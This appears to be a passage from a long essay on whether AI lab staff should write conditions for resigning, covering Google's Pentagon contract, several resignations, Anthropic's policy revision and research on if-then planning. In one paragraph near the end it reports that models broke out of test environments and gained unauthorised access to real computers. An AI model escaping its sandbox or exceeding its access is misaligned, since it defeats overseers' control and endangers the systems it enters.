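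Two lawyers quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* thought the statement gave very little protection. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, read "should not" to mean that Google would not welcome such a use, but that the Pentagon would not be in breach if it went ahead. Amos Toh, of New York University's Brennan Center, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves each attack. OpenAI appeared to have secured slightly better terms, since it reported keeping full control of its safety systems.

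Google replied that it had only extended an agreement from the previous November and still supported the consensus against using AI for these purposes without human oversight. It told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to be among the firms supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (*Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, 2026).

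Walker's argument supports working with the Pentagon, but not necessarily on these terms. A company could sell software for logistics, medicine or missile defence and still refuse to supply it for autonomous attacks. Google could answer that the Pentagon was not offering that choice in 2026, and that rivals would have taken the work. Both may be true, but companies usually join a race because they expect rivals to go ahead without them, so a pledge that can be dropped for that reason would rarely bind anyone.

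### Does the contract breach the pledge?

The case that it does goes roughly like this:

1. Signers promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.
2. The Pentagon wants such weapons and has not ruled out fully autonomous ones.
3. Google supplies the Pentagon with its best models and has given up any right to veto lawful uses.
4. Someone who stays at Google and improves those models therefore supports the weapons.

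The last step depends on what "support" means. On a narrow reading, a signer supports a weapon only by knowingly helping with it. Nobody has shown such a breach, as there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used Google's models in an autonomous weapon. Google also withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg. Evidently Google can still turn down a project that is obviously a weapon.

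On a very broad reading, anyone who makes a useful general technology supports every use of it, so nobody who publishes a model for free download could honestly sign the pledge. Turner's reading falls in between. A signer supports autonomous weapons by supplying something useful for making them to a buyer who wants such weapons, after the signer's company has agreed not to restrict the buyer. This reading seems closest to how the public would have understood the pledge in 2018. It applies much more clearly to Hassabis, who ran the laboratory, than to a junior engineer there working on electricity grids.

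The narrow reading is less reassuring than it looks because the Pentagon will not tell Google which operations its models assisted. The protesting employees argued in their letter to Pichai that Google could be sure of avoiding such harms only by refusing all classified work. Turner thought this was the wrong place to draw the line but signed anyway. Google's spokesperson described the arrangement as access through an API, the interface that ordinary customers use. Turner suspects that the models run on military servers with no connection to Google, which would leave the company unable to monitor them.

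Stricter terms might not have solved this. The Decoder reports that the military used Maven, the programme Google left in 2018, to select targets in the war with Iran, with help from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had kept its restrictions, but its chief executive still did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school. A signer who waits for proof that a model has been used in an autonomous weapon will probably never get it. People can observe a company giving up control over how the military uses its models, so that can serve as a trigger.

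Turner argues that a signer who is still at Google has three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it and why, or quit. This is fairer than demanding resignations, because it allows for a narrow reading of the pledge. If Hassabis thought that "support" covered only deliberate work on weapons, he could have explained this in a paragraph. His remarks about principles don't provide that explanation, because he made them about a year before the contract and was defending Google's policy, not his own pledge.

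Dean had less excuse for silence. According to a short news item on AI Directory, he had written during the Anthropic dispute that his position had not changed since he signed the pledge. When the press revealed Google's contract two months later, neither he nor Pichai commented, though both posted that day to celebrate Google Translate's twentieth anniversary. Dean may have been bound by confidentiality, or still arguing in private. Turner worries that when signers stay and give no reason, governments and companies learn they can safely ignore the next pledge.

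### Who left Google, and when

Five departures bear on the contract:

| Person | Role | Left or gave notice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, DeepMind | June 2026 | The Pentagon contract |
| René Mayrhofer | Director, Android platform security | June 2026 | The AI contracts, and a management that had lost its "moral compass" |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist | August 2026 | To start a company |
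| Andreas Kirsch | Research scientist, DeepMind | October 2026 | Inadequate oversight of military AI |
| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer, DeepMind | October 2026 | Work for the US and Israeli militaries |

Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* confirms that by early August, multiple employees had publicly blamed the Pentagon contract for their resignations. There are probably others, since the BBC spoke to several people who had left or were leaving. They are very few compared with the roughly 600 who signed the letter to Pichai. But the signers had asked Google to refuse the contract without promising to leave if it didn't, so the difference doesn't show how many people broke a promise.

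Turner left on 9 June, six weeks after Google signed, and writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* of being simply unable to do any more work. Turner had begun to think about leaving in February, after realising that Google would probably sign, and estimated that a refusal would have delayed the departure by a few months. Turner had no new job and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Collins (2026) reported the same month, in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, that Mayrhofer called his decision to leave "unavoidable".

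The others took longer to resign. When the news broke in April, Kirsch called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and wondered publicly how he was supposed to do his work that day. He resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday. She too resigned nearly six months later. In her farewell letter she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have a net positive effect on society. A soft line relies on this kind of judgement, and hers covered the whole race to build general-purpose AI, which began before she joined.

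It isn't clear why they took so long. London staff began a union drive in May, so people who objected to the contract had a reason to stay and see whether collective pressure would work. They also had reasons to keep quiet. Liguori told the BBC that in principle her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Google pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns and its rules against retaliation.

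Dean's exit is the hardest to interpret. On 5 August Google announced that he was leaving after 27 years to found a company with three senior colleagues. Turner added a note to the original essay, crediting Dean in its heading with honouring his pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon. Dean told a reporter that the group wanted the fun and freedom of a startup, and that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them.

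The timing of Dean's departure is weak evidence of anything else. Google had missed several deadlines for its main model, and other leading researchers had left for Anthropic and OpenAI in June. Someone with Dean's wealth and reputation had good reasons to start a company that summer, whatever he thought about weapons. He is no longer improving models for a company with this contract, so he may now be keeping the pledge. But he left more than three months after Google signed the contract and did not mention it, so Google had no reason to think its chief scientist had left because of it. If Turner was right about how much Dean mattered, Dean's best time to threaten to leave was in March.

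None of these departures has visibly changed the contract. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that staff have much less influence than in 2018, when a petition and a few threats to resign helped end Google's work on Maven. Google had dismissed more than two dozen people after protests in 2024 against its work for Israel. By August it had declined to recognise the new union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people drawn by the company's original mission could leave, but that people early in their careers would be ready to replace them.

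### Anthropic changes its policy

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, three days before the Pentagon's deadline. The original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly" required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up with the models' abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this commitment as covering both development and deployment. Version 3.0 dropped that general promise.

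In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked, improve what hadn't, and make its decisions more transparent. It was blunter with *Business Insider*, where, according to Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Part of the promise remains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors, and Anthropic still promises to pause in some circumstances when it is in the lead.

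There is a reasonable case for the change, since a pause by one company might only let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy from the beginning, and had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a defender of the new version inside the company admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its word.

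Zac Hatfield-Dodds's quit conditions include a severe or wilful violation of the policy. He did not count the new version as a violation, because he saw changing a policy as different from breaking it. The forum user who had asked about this thought Anthropic was always likely to change the policy once it became too burdensome, and doubted that announcing a change beforehand could make much difference to whether the company was good.

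The fault the user found affects any trigger tied to a document the employer can edit. Suppose an employee promises to leave if the company breaks its safety policy, and the company later finds one of the rules too burdensome. It amends the rule by the proper procedure, then does what the old rule would have forbidden. It has never broken the policy in force, so the employee's condition is never met. Such a condition applies when a company breaks its rules carelessly or secretly, but not when it openly decides to abandon them. Most people who write a condition like this probably worry at least as much about the open decision.

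Hatfield-Dodds's answer still has some merit, because employees, customers and governments can object to a public policy change but not to a breach they never hear about. Judging by the examples Hatfield-Dodds gave, such as knowingly misleading risk reports, the condition is mainly a test of honesty, and the soft lines cover changes that make the company less safe. But someone who read only the original phrase might easily have thought it protected the promise to pause.

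The same thing had already happened at Google. A DeepMind employee who had promised in 2018 to leave if Google broke its AI principles would not have had to leave when it signed the Pentagon contract, because Google had deleted the relevant principle almost fifteen months earlier. But Google did not write the autonomous-weapons pledge and could not amend it, so Turner could still hold Dean and Hassabis to its original words eight years later.

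Anthropic's two decisions that week would have confused anyone relying on a soft line about its integrity. It gave up a general promise to pause because its competitors would not do the same. But it refused to give up its limits on weapons and surveillance, although competitors were giving way and the government was threatening serious damage to its business. This was possibly because a pause would have lost Anthropic its place in the race, while refusing the Pentagon mainly put revenue at risk. That was not obvious at the time, since a commenter on Turner's essay recalled that Anthropic could not be sure Amazon and Google would keep supplying its computing power.

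Nobody appears to have publicly resigned from Anthropic over version 3.0, but this doesn't show that everyone there accepted it. Some may have left without giving a reason, and others may have had a quit condition about the policy and decided, like Hatfield-Dodds, that the condition did not apply. Jacob Coxon later resigned over the safety of AI more generally.

### Has anyone left because of a condition they had written?

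There seems to be no documented case of someone leaving a frontier AI company because a quit condition they had recorded beforehand was met. Liguori, Kirsch and Mayrhofer explained their reasons when they left or shortly before. William Saunders published his principles only after resigning from OpenAI.

Turner comes closest to having set a quit condition in advance. On 1 January 2026, before the campaign began, Turner recorded a forecast on a prediction website of the chance of leaving DeepMind that year. But this was a forecast rather than a promise, and it specified no event that would trigger a resignation. When Turner joined DeepMind, an acquaintance had also offered to "precommit to considering you a massive jerk" if Turner ever did anything selfish for the sake of Google shares. The offer was a joke, but it meant that someone outside the company would be watching for signs that the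 shares were weakening Turner's principles. After the resignation, the acquaintance wrote that the offer had not been needed.

Some of Turner's colleagues came close to stating conditions before Google signed. Certain messages in DeepMind's internal discussion channel let people hint that they would leave if the deal went through, but later deny that they had meant it. This protected them from retaliation, but also meant that nobody could hold them to it. The senior staff who had agreed to follow Dean could also stay at Google without breaking their promise, because it depended on an act that, as far as anyone knows, never happened.

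The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence against quit conditions than it may appear, because very few people have published one. Someone who honored a private condition by leaving quietly would look like any other researcher changing jobs. Someone who quietly abandoned one would be even harder to find, because they would still be at work.

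## Does writing a condition down help, and how should it be worded?

Writing a quit condition down probably helps a little, if it names an event the writer will recognise and an action they can take straight away. Nobody seems to have studied quit conditions among AI staff, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments on abandoning failing projects and from a much larger literature on plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y".

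### Targets set in advance

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it themselves, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared six ways of reducing it among people who had made an investment and then heard that it was doing badly. Three worked best: having people write down minimum targets and change policy if the project missed them, making a bad result less threatening, and telling people that others would judge how they made the decision. Listing the pros and cons of each option in detail did not help, according to *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix).

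A later experiment partly contradicts the encouraging result on targets. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding and colleagues (1997) asked senior executives to decide whether to continue with failing new products. Executives who had committed to their own stopping rule at launch did not do much better than those without one. Pala and colleagues report that the methods that worked best were giving executives a predetermined stopping rule and separating the later decision from the original one.

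The two experiments gave conflicting results on rules people write for themselves, which is what a quit condition is. One guess is that the executives were better at finding reasons why their own rule didn't apply. A researcher can hedge by explaining their worry to a friend and letting the friend choose the threshold.

FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's work, which failed even though its materials were as close to the originals as possible. That attempt tested the finding about judging how people decide. The finding about targets remains unrefuted mainly because nobody on FORRT's list has tried to repeat it.

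### Planning to switch and planning to think

Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, compared close equivalents of an exit line (a condition that obliges a person to leave) and a review line. They gave 183 people at the University of Hamburg a general-knowledge test and let each choose whether to see one, two or three questions at a time. Everyone had to justify their choice in writing, which makes people reluctant to change it.

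Some participants then repeated a goal to themselves: "I will only work with the best strategy!" Others added a plan for what to do if they received disappointing feedback. Half of the planners said they would switch strategy, and the other half said they would think about how things had been going.

After twenty screens of questions, the computer told everyone that they had done rather poorly on the first ten. By then, half of them had seen their scores improve sharply over the last ten screens, and the other half had seen their scores collapse. (The researchers had made up all the scores, and the choice of strategy made no difference.) These are the shares who switched:

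| What people told themselves | Switched after scores fell | Switched after scores rose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 32% |
| Goal only | 39% | 36% |
| Goal, and a plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| Goal, and a plan to think | 70% | 35% |

The goal alone had almost no effect. "I will stay only while the company takes safety seriously" is the same kind of goal. The plan to switch worked whether recent scores were good or bad. The plan to think worked after bad scores, but after good ones, people who had made it behaved much like people with no plan.

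This is a serious problem for review lines at an AI company, because a trigger will almost always come with some good news. The company may drop a safeguard in the same month it announces a new safety team. If the good news reliably predicts what will happen next, a person should take it into account, and a review line lets them do so. Henderson and colleagues conclude that the plan to switch is better when such signs are misleading.

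In a second experiment, 48 people at New York University imagined commuting to a new job and learning that their boss thought their punctuality was poor. They rated how likely they were to change their way of travelling, from 1 to 7. With no time limit, the plan to switch and the plan to think did about equally well, at 4.5 and 4.6. When people had 5.5 seconds to answer, ratings rose to 6.7 with the plan to switch and fell to 4.1 with the plan to think. A researcher will have longer than that, but time pressure might also weaken a review held in the week of a big product launch.

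These experiments were small. The first had about 23 people in each cell of the table, so the gap between 39 and 58 percent is four or five people. In the main analysis, the evidence that good news weakened the plan to think was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), though a separate analysis of that group was significant. The experiments also date from the 2000s, like the penny-jar result, which did not replicate, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this table.

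In an earlier pilot study by the same researchers, people who planned to switch strategies did so more often than other participants, but were no more dissatisfied with their first strategy. The plan seems to have helped them act on their judgement without changing it. If so, a written condition may help a researcher who can see that a trigger has occurred, but do little for one whose managers have persuaded them that it hasn't.

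### How much if-then plans help in general

Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, pooled 642 tests of if-then plans. The average benefit ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the outcome. For changes in behaviour it was 0.27, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*. With an effect of that size, about 61 percent of people with a plan do better than the average person without one, compared with 50 percent if plans had no effect.

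The true figure may be lower, because journals tend to publish successes. One correction for this reduces the average across all outcomes from 0.36 to 0.15, though another barely changes it. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people were highly motivated, and when people rehearsed them. A researcher can rehearse a quit condition by rereading it every few months and drafting a resignation letter.

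The effect of making a plan varies widely outside the laboratory. The Behavioral Scientist describes a trial in which 92 percent of women who planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening attended one, compared with 69 percent of those who made no plan. But that trial had only 114 participants, most of whom already wanted to go. In another trial, callers helped people plan how they would vote. Among the 287,228 registered Democrats included, turnout was 43.8 percent for those assigned a call and 42.9 percent for the rest. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) pooled 12 comparisons and found that planners reported eating about a quarter of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day.

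Resigning demands much more of a person than eating an apple. *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) describes three experiments in which 240 students had to pick matching cards as fast as possible, but the quickest choice brought a penalty. When the penalty was a burst of noise or some extra key presses, students with an if-then plan kept making that choice about as often as before, while students with only a goal made it less often. When the penalty was money, the rate at which students made that choice fell between the start and the end from 72 to 31 percent for those with a plan, and from 60 to 39 percent for those with only a goal.

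Bieleke and colleagues treat this as good news, because it shows that plans leave people free to stop when the drawbacks are too great. But it is discouraging for anyone who hopes a written plan will help them quit despite losing a salary and unvested shares.

Leaving a career differs from these tasks in other ways. In the general-knowledge test, only minutes passed between the plan and the trigger, the feedback was unmistakable and switching took one click. A researcher may wait years for an event whose meaning people dispute. In the experiments, carrying on counted as a mistake, whereas a safety researcher may be right to stay. The evidence is therefore some guide to how to word a condition, but a very poor guide to whether anyone will act on it.

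### Rewriting one condition

Suppose a researcher at Google DeepMind had written in January 2019, "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously." This condition doesn't refer to a specific event. On any day since then, Google's managers would have said the company still took safety seriously, and most would have been sincere.

The researcher first has to ask what they meant by safety. Perhaps they cared most about what Google would let other people do with its AI. Google's 2018 AI principles set limits on this in a section headed "Applications we will not pursue", which covered surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" as well as weapons. The researcher could save a dated copy and write two lines that refer to it:

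| | Review line | Exit line |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Google changes, replaces or breaks any part of the saved section | Google agrees to supply AI to a military or police customer and gives up the power to refuse uses that the saved section rules out |
| Evidence | The current web page compared with the saved copy, or reports of a breach from two news organisations | The contract, a company statement, or matching reports from two news organisations that Google does not deny within two weeks |
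| Judge | The researcher and a named friend outside the industry | The friend alone, in doubtful cases |
| Action | Within a month, take two days off, meet the friend and write a page on whether to stay. If there is no page after 60 days, give notice | Give notice within 30 days |
| Review date | Every January | Every January |

Both triggers refer to the saved copy, so Google cannot change what they mean by editing its website. An edit sets off the review. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's published line about Anthropic's safety policy was not tied to a dated text.

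The actions are deliberately small and concrete. Melum and Martiny-Huenger argue that an if-then plan needs a cue the person can perceive and a response they can carry out directly, because people forget preparatory steps. A researcher can carry out "book two days off" directly, but not "leave". The 60-day rule matters because without it, a researcher who never got round to the review would in effect have decided to stay.

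The researcher could use the page to ask whether their reasons for staying would have persuaded them in January 2019. This is better than listing pros and cons, which did not help Simonson and Staw's participants. They could also write that leaving would not mean they had been wrong to join. Making failure less threatening was one of the methods that worked for Simonson and Staw, but Dunegan tested a related idea in a working organisation, lowering the risk that a project would fail, and found no support for it.

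Google's deletion of its bans on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025 would have triggered the review line. The researcher might reasonably have stayed, since Google had not yet signed anything that the old text ruled out. News reports in late April 2026 that the Pentagon contract gave Google no veto would have triggered the exit line. The researcher would then have given notice by about the end of May, whereas the original sentence might never have been triggered.

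Of course, it is much easier to write a good condition for 2019 after seeing what happened in 2026.

### Narrow and broad triggers

Someone writing in 2019 might well have chosen "I will leave if Google builds an autonomous weapon". That condition is clear but too narrow, because Google only supplied the model and would probably never learn whether the model had ended up in a weapon.

The researcher could instead have chosen "I will leave if Google does any work on military drones". That condition might have been met in early 2026, when Google briefly took part in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, and the researcher could have resigned just as the company's own ethics review was working. "Any military contract" would be even broader, covering logistics and missile defence, both of which Alex Turner's proposed contract terms for Google deliberately allowed.

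To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the company has a 5 percent chance each year of doing something its researcher would consider a real breach.

| Trigger | Goes off if there is a breach | Goes off if there is no breach | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| Narrow | 40% | 1% | 68% |

The broad trigger catches nearly every breach, but about four in five of its alarms are false. (The yearly probability is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for a real alarm and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for a false one.) About two in three of the narrow trigger's alarms are real, but it misses most breaches. A false alarm on a review line takes up a couple of days, while one on an exit line makes someone leave a job unnecessarily. It therefore makes sense to have both, with broad triggers for reviews and narrow ones for exits.

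A broad condition still has to be easy to recognise. Bieleke and colleagues describe a trial in which 133 office workers made plans to be more active. Plans for one general situation, being tempted not to exercise, worked as well as plans for ten specific situations. But people know at once when they are tempted to skip the gym, and it is harder to tell when a company has become less serious about safety.

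### The friend, the savings and the delay

The friend should keep a copy of the condition, so that the researcher cannot misremember it without anyone noticing. The friend should also have real power to decide. Simonson and Staw found that people choose better when they expect to be asked how they decided, but that part of their work failed to replicate. There is somewhat more support for giving the later decision to a different person, which was among the best methods in the experiments with executives. Dunegan also found conditional support for it in a working organisation.

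The friend will often lack confidential information. This matters less for the exit line above, which the friend can judge from public evidence. For the review line, the researcher can at least say what kind of evidence reassured them. The friend should not own shares in the company or hope to work there.

If-then plans seem to fail when following them costs money, so savings are important. Someone who saves half of their take-home pay can save a year's living costs in one year, while someone who saves a quarter needs three years. The savings should cover a realistic job search and any costs of losing a work visa or health insurance. Turner left Google without another job, and a commenter on *why i left google deepmind* pointed out that many colleagues would be less prepared to do that.

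Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, argues that no precautions are enough and that safety staff should quit. In reply, the commenter who proposed public yellow and red lines accepted that nothing might work but still suggested that staff plan how to check whether the company is influencing them. The January review is a good time for this. Each year the researcher could write down their estimate of the probability that the company does net harm and give it to the friend before looking at earlier estimates. If the estimates fell steadily, the friend could ask what evidence explained the change, though the fall would not prove that the job had distorted the researcher's judgement.

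The researcher also needs a rule for revising the condition, because they will learn more and some of the wording will turn out to be silly. One simple rule is that any change that loosens the condition takes effect after 90 days, and the old wording applies to anything the company does or announces before then. This lets the researcher correct mistakes, but not relax a line just as the company is about to cross it. Turner's proposal for Google included a similar safeguard. The company could have dissolved the proposed review body only after giving notice and disclosing which problems remained unresolved.

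Ninety days is a compromise. A much shorter delay might fall entirely within the period when staff already know a change is coming, and a much longer one would leave people stuck with wording they know is wrong.

### Will the lines be in the wrong places?

Demis Hassabis has made the main objection to fixing lines in advance. *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind quoted in *why i left google deepmind*, describes his failed attempt to negotiate an arrangement with Google that would protect safety without relying on trust. He came to think that writing a charter of bright lines years ahead was unrealistic because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places", and that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis. It seemed better to him to earn the trust of Google's managers, take part in the discussion when a safety question came up, and adapt.

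Google's 2018 principles partly support his view. Their ban on weapons depended on a product's principal purpose, and the principal purpose of a general-purpose AI model is not to injure people. A lawyer could therefore argue that the 2026 contract would have complied with the ban Google had deleted. Whoever wrote the principles was probably imagining a product built for a particular job, and overlooked general-purpose models.

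Turner replies, as with Google's edited principles, that a principle has to bind people even when breaking it seems to do more good than harm. Turner also thinks that a person who takes part in decisions is no better protected in a crisis than a board. They face the same pressure with less transparency, and their shares, friendships at work and self-image all give them reasons to go along. Hassabis was in that position throughout the Pentagon negotiations, and Google still signed a contract with no binding limits, though Turner allows that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse.

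Turner adds that Hassabis adopted this philosophy only after Google refused the arrangement he wanted. The timing is a good reason to examine the philosophy carefully, but it doesn't make it false.

Hassabis and Turner can both be right, because a line can be in the wrong place and still be a better guide than the judgement of someone under pressure. A review line almost completely answers Hassabis's objection, since a badly placed one wastes only a few days. It does much less to answer Turner's, because at the review the researcher will weigh benefits against harms, which is what Hassabis said Google's principles had always required. The German students who had planned only to think usually kept their strategy when their latest scores were good. The friend, the fixed question and the 60-day rule make it harder for researchers to talk themselves into staying, but a clever researcher could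 still do so.

A researcher needs exit lines for Turner's purpose, at least for the few things they would refuse to be part of no matter the benefits. Hassabis's objection mostly doesn't apply to some of these lines. A researcher who promises to leave if the company knowingly lies to a regulator about a dangerous test result is unlikely to find a few years later that the line was in the wrong place. But a promise to leave if a model passes a certain score on a particular test could look foolish within months, so it would be better as a review line.

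Hassabis was also talking about a charter for a whole company, where the objection is stronger. A company bound by a badly chosen condition might have to abandon an important product or fall behind a less careful rival, while an individual would leave one job they could have kept.

Even an exit line can be a little flexible if the friend may waive it when events have made it absurd. The researcher shouldn't have that power, because the company has had years to influence their judgement.

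## Is leaving the right response when a condition is met?

A researcher who writes an exit line answers this question in advance, but still needs a good reason for the answer. One who writes a review line decides whether to leave once the condition is met. Leaving is easiest to justify for researchers who make AI models more capable, and hardest for those whose safety work nobody outside the company could do. In either case, threatening to leave can achieve more than leaving if the employer can grant what the researcher wants.

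### The case for leaving

In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called on safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work does too little to slow a dangerous race, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

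Suppose a researcher finds a way to stop a model from deceiving its users. The model becomes safer, but the company also loses a reason to delay its release. Safety research could therefore make each model less dangerous while speeding up the release of the next one.

Bengio also admitted to years of motivated reasoning. He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that somebody else would fix them in time, because this let him continue the work he loved. He was a university professor, so people can evidently reason this way without owning shares in a frontier AI company.

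Another argument is that safety staff lend their employer credibility, because recruits and regulators may trust a company more if people known for worrying about AI risk work there. Carlsmith took this seriously and wrote his essay on joining Anthropic partly to show how limited his endorsement was. He acknowledged that joining still sent some signal, since he would have been less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. But far more people will notice that Anthropic hired him than will read his reservations.

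Staying may also make the danger harder to believe in. The May 2026 proposal for a collective pledge to stop work suggests that when the people who know the technology best keep building it, the public may infer that the risks are not severe.

People who leave may also be able to speak more freely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the risks of AI, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). How much freedom a person gains depends on the employer. Sofia Liguori's contract with Google barred her from criticising the company even after she left. Evan Hubinger, however, could write publicly while working at Anthropic that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

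Researchers who leave also need somewhere useful to go. Bengio wants people to join efforts such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He has an interest in recruiting, but a funded alternative makes leaving more attractive. LawZero could not hire everyone, though. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing power, $200 million would pay for 40 people for five years.

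In late August 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and doubts that governments will find the will to slow AI down while that remains true. METR can help to show that outside checks are possible. For many safety researchers, joining an outside evaluator seems a better plan than leaving the field, because they can keep using what they know. But the evaluator still needs companies to give it access.

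### The case for staying

The usual reason for staying is that somebody worse would take the job. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop.

In a fuller version of this argument, one forum user said that when a worried researcher quits, the company hires someone slightly less competent and much less aware of the risks. The user argued that if large numbers had quit earlier, the recent incidents of AI agents going rogue would have happened about a year later, at companies that had lost most of the people who cared. In the user's view, those companies would have disclosed less and covered up more, and a pause or regulation would now be less likely.

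This is a good argument, but it concedes an extra year, which many people who want safety staff to leave would be very happy with. The user expected much less delay if only some of the worried researchers quit. The user guessed that this would slow AI by 1 percent and reduce the field's awareness of risk by 10 percent, though nobody has measured either effect.

There is some evidence that companies with worried staff disclose embarrassing things. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computers (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Someone at each company had to investigate and agree to tell the public. But the organisations whose systems the models entered could also have gone public, so it is unclear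 how much safety staff influenced the announcements.

If a researcher's replacement would do nearly the same safety work, leaving does little harm, but staying also does little good. The choice depends on how much more good the researcher would do than their replacement, compared with what the researcher could do elsewhere. Hubinger, who has worked on alignment for almost a decade, would be hard to replace, but a recent graduate on a large team probably wouldn't be.

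Another user replied that people can put the same effort into opposing a company from outside. Their example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and started the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. The user thought Kokotajlo had done more good by leaving than he could have by staying. That may be right, but he is one of the best-known people to have quit, and most who quit will have much less influence.

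Some people stay so that they can raise the alarm at a critical moment. A critic who advises engineers against joining frontier companies sees three problems with this plan:

- Companies will probably reserve the most alarming information for senior staff.
- A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because the company can keep them away from sensitive work afterwards.
- There may never be a single event that outsiders would recognise as proof of danger.

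The second problem encourages people to keep waiting, as in the effectiveness trap. It applies less to someone like Hubinger, who gave a warning under his own name without revealing secrets and could give another.

Carlsmith's point that a person can do good by joining a harmful institution applies equally to staying at one. He accepts that an employee will, by default, strengthen whatever their organisation is doing, but thinks a particular person's work can outweigh this.

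Suppose a company raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and one of its safety researchers lowers it by 0.02 points. The researcher's presence also helps the company recruit and reassure regulators, which adds back 0.005 points. On balance, the researcher reduces the risk by 0.015 points, so they should stay unless they could reduce it by more elsewhere.

Carlsmith adds that good consequences may not settle whether taking part is permissible. His intuition is that it is both good and permissible for some people he knows, including Hubinger. The argument seems sound, but it is easy to misuse. Researchers can see the good their own work does, but they help the company through other people's reactions, which they rarely see. They are therefore likely to underestimate the 0.005.

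### Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a TIME interview, reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he had concluded that AI was speeding up and was not under control, and that no single breakthrough had made him leave.

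Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. None of the interviews mentions a quit condition he had written beforehand. A condition about broken promises, like some of those Zac Hatfield-Dodds published, would probably not have led him to resign.

Within a day, Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about how seriously people inside took the danger. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both stayed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) interprets the difference to mean that Hubinger thought fear of less careful rivals was a good enough reason to keep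 working there, and Coxon no longer did. Hubinger didn't give this reason in his reply, but he wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

Their jobs may explain their different choices better than their beliefs do. If Anthropic replaced Coxon with someone slightly worse, its models would improve slightly more slowly, which he would welcome, but if it replaced Hubinger with someone slightly worse, its alignment research would suffer. They could therefore agree completely about the danger, choose differently, and both be right. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) obscures this difference by calling Coxon a former safety researcher.

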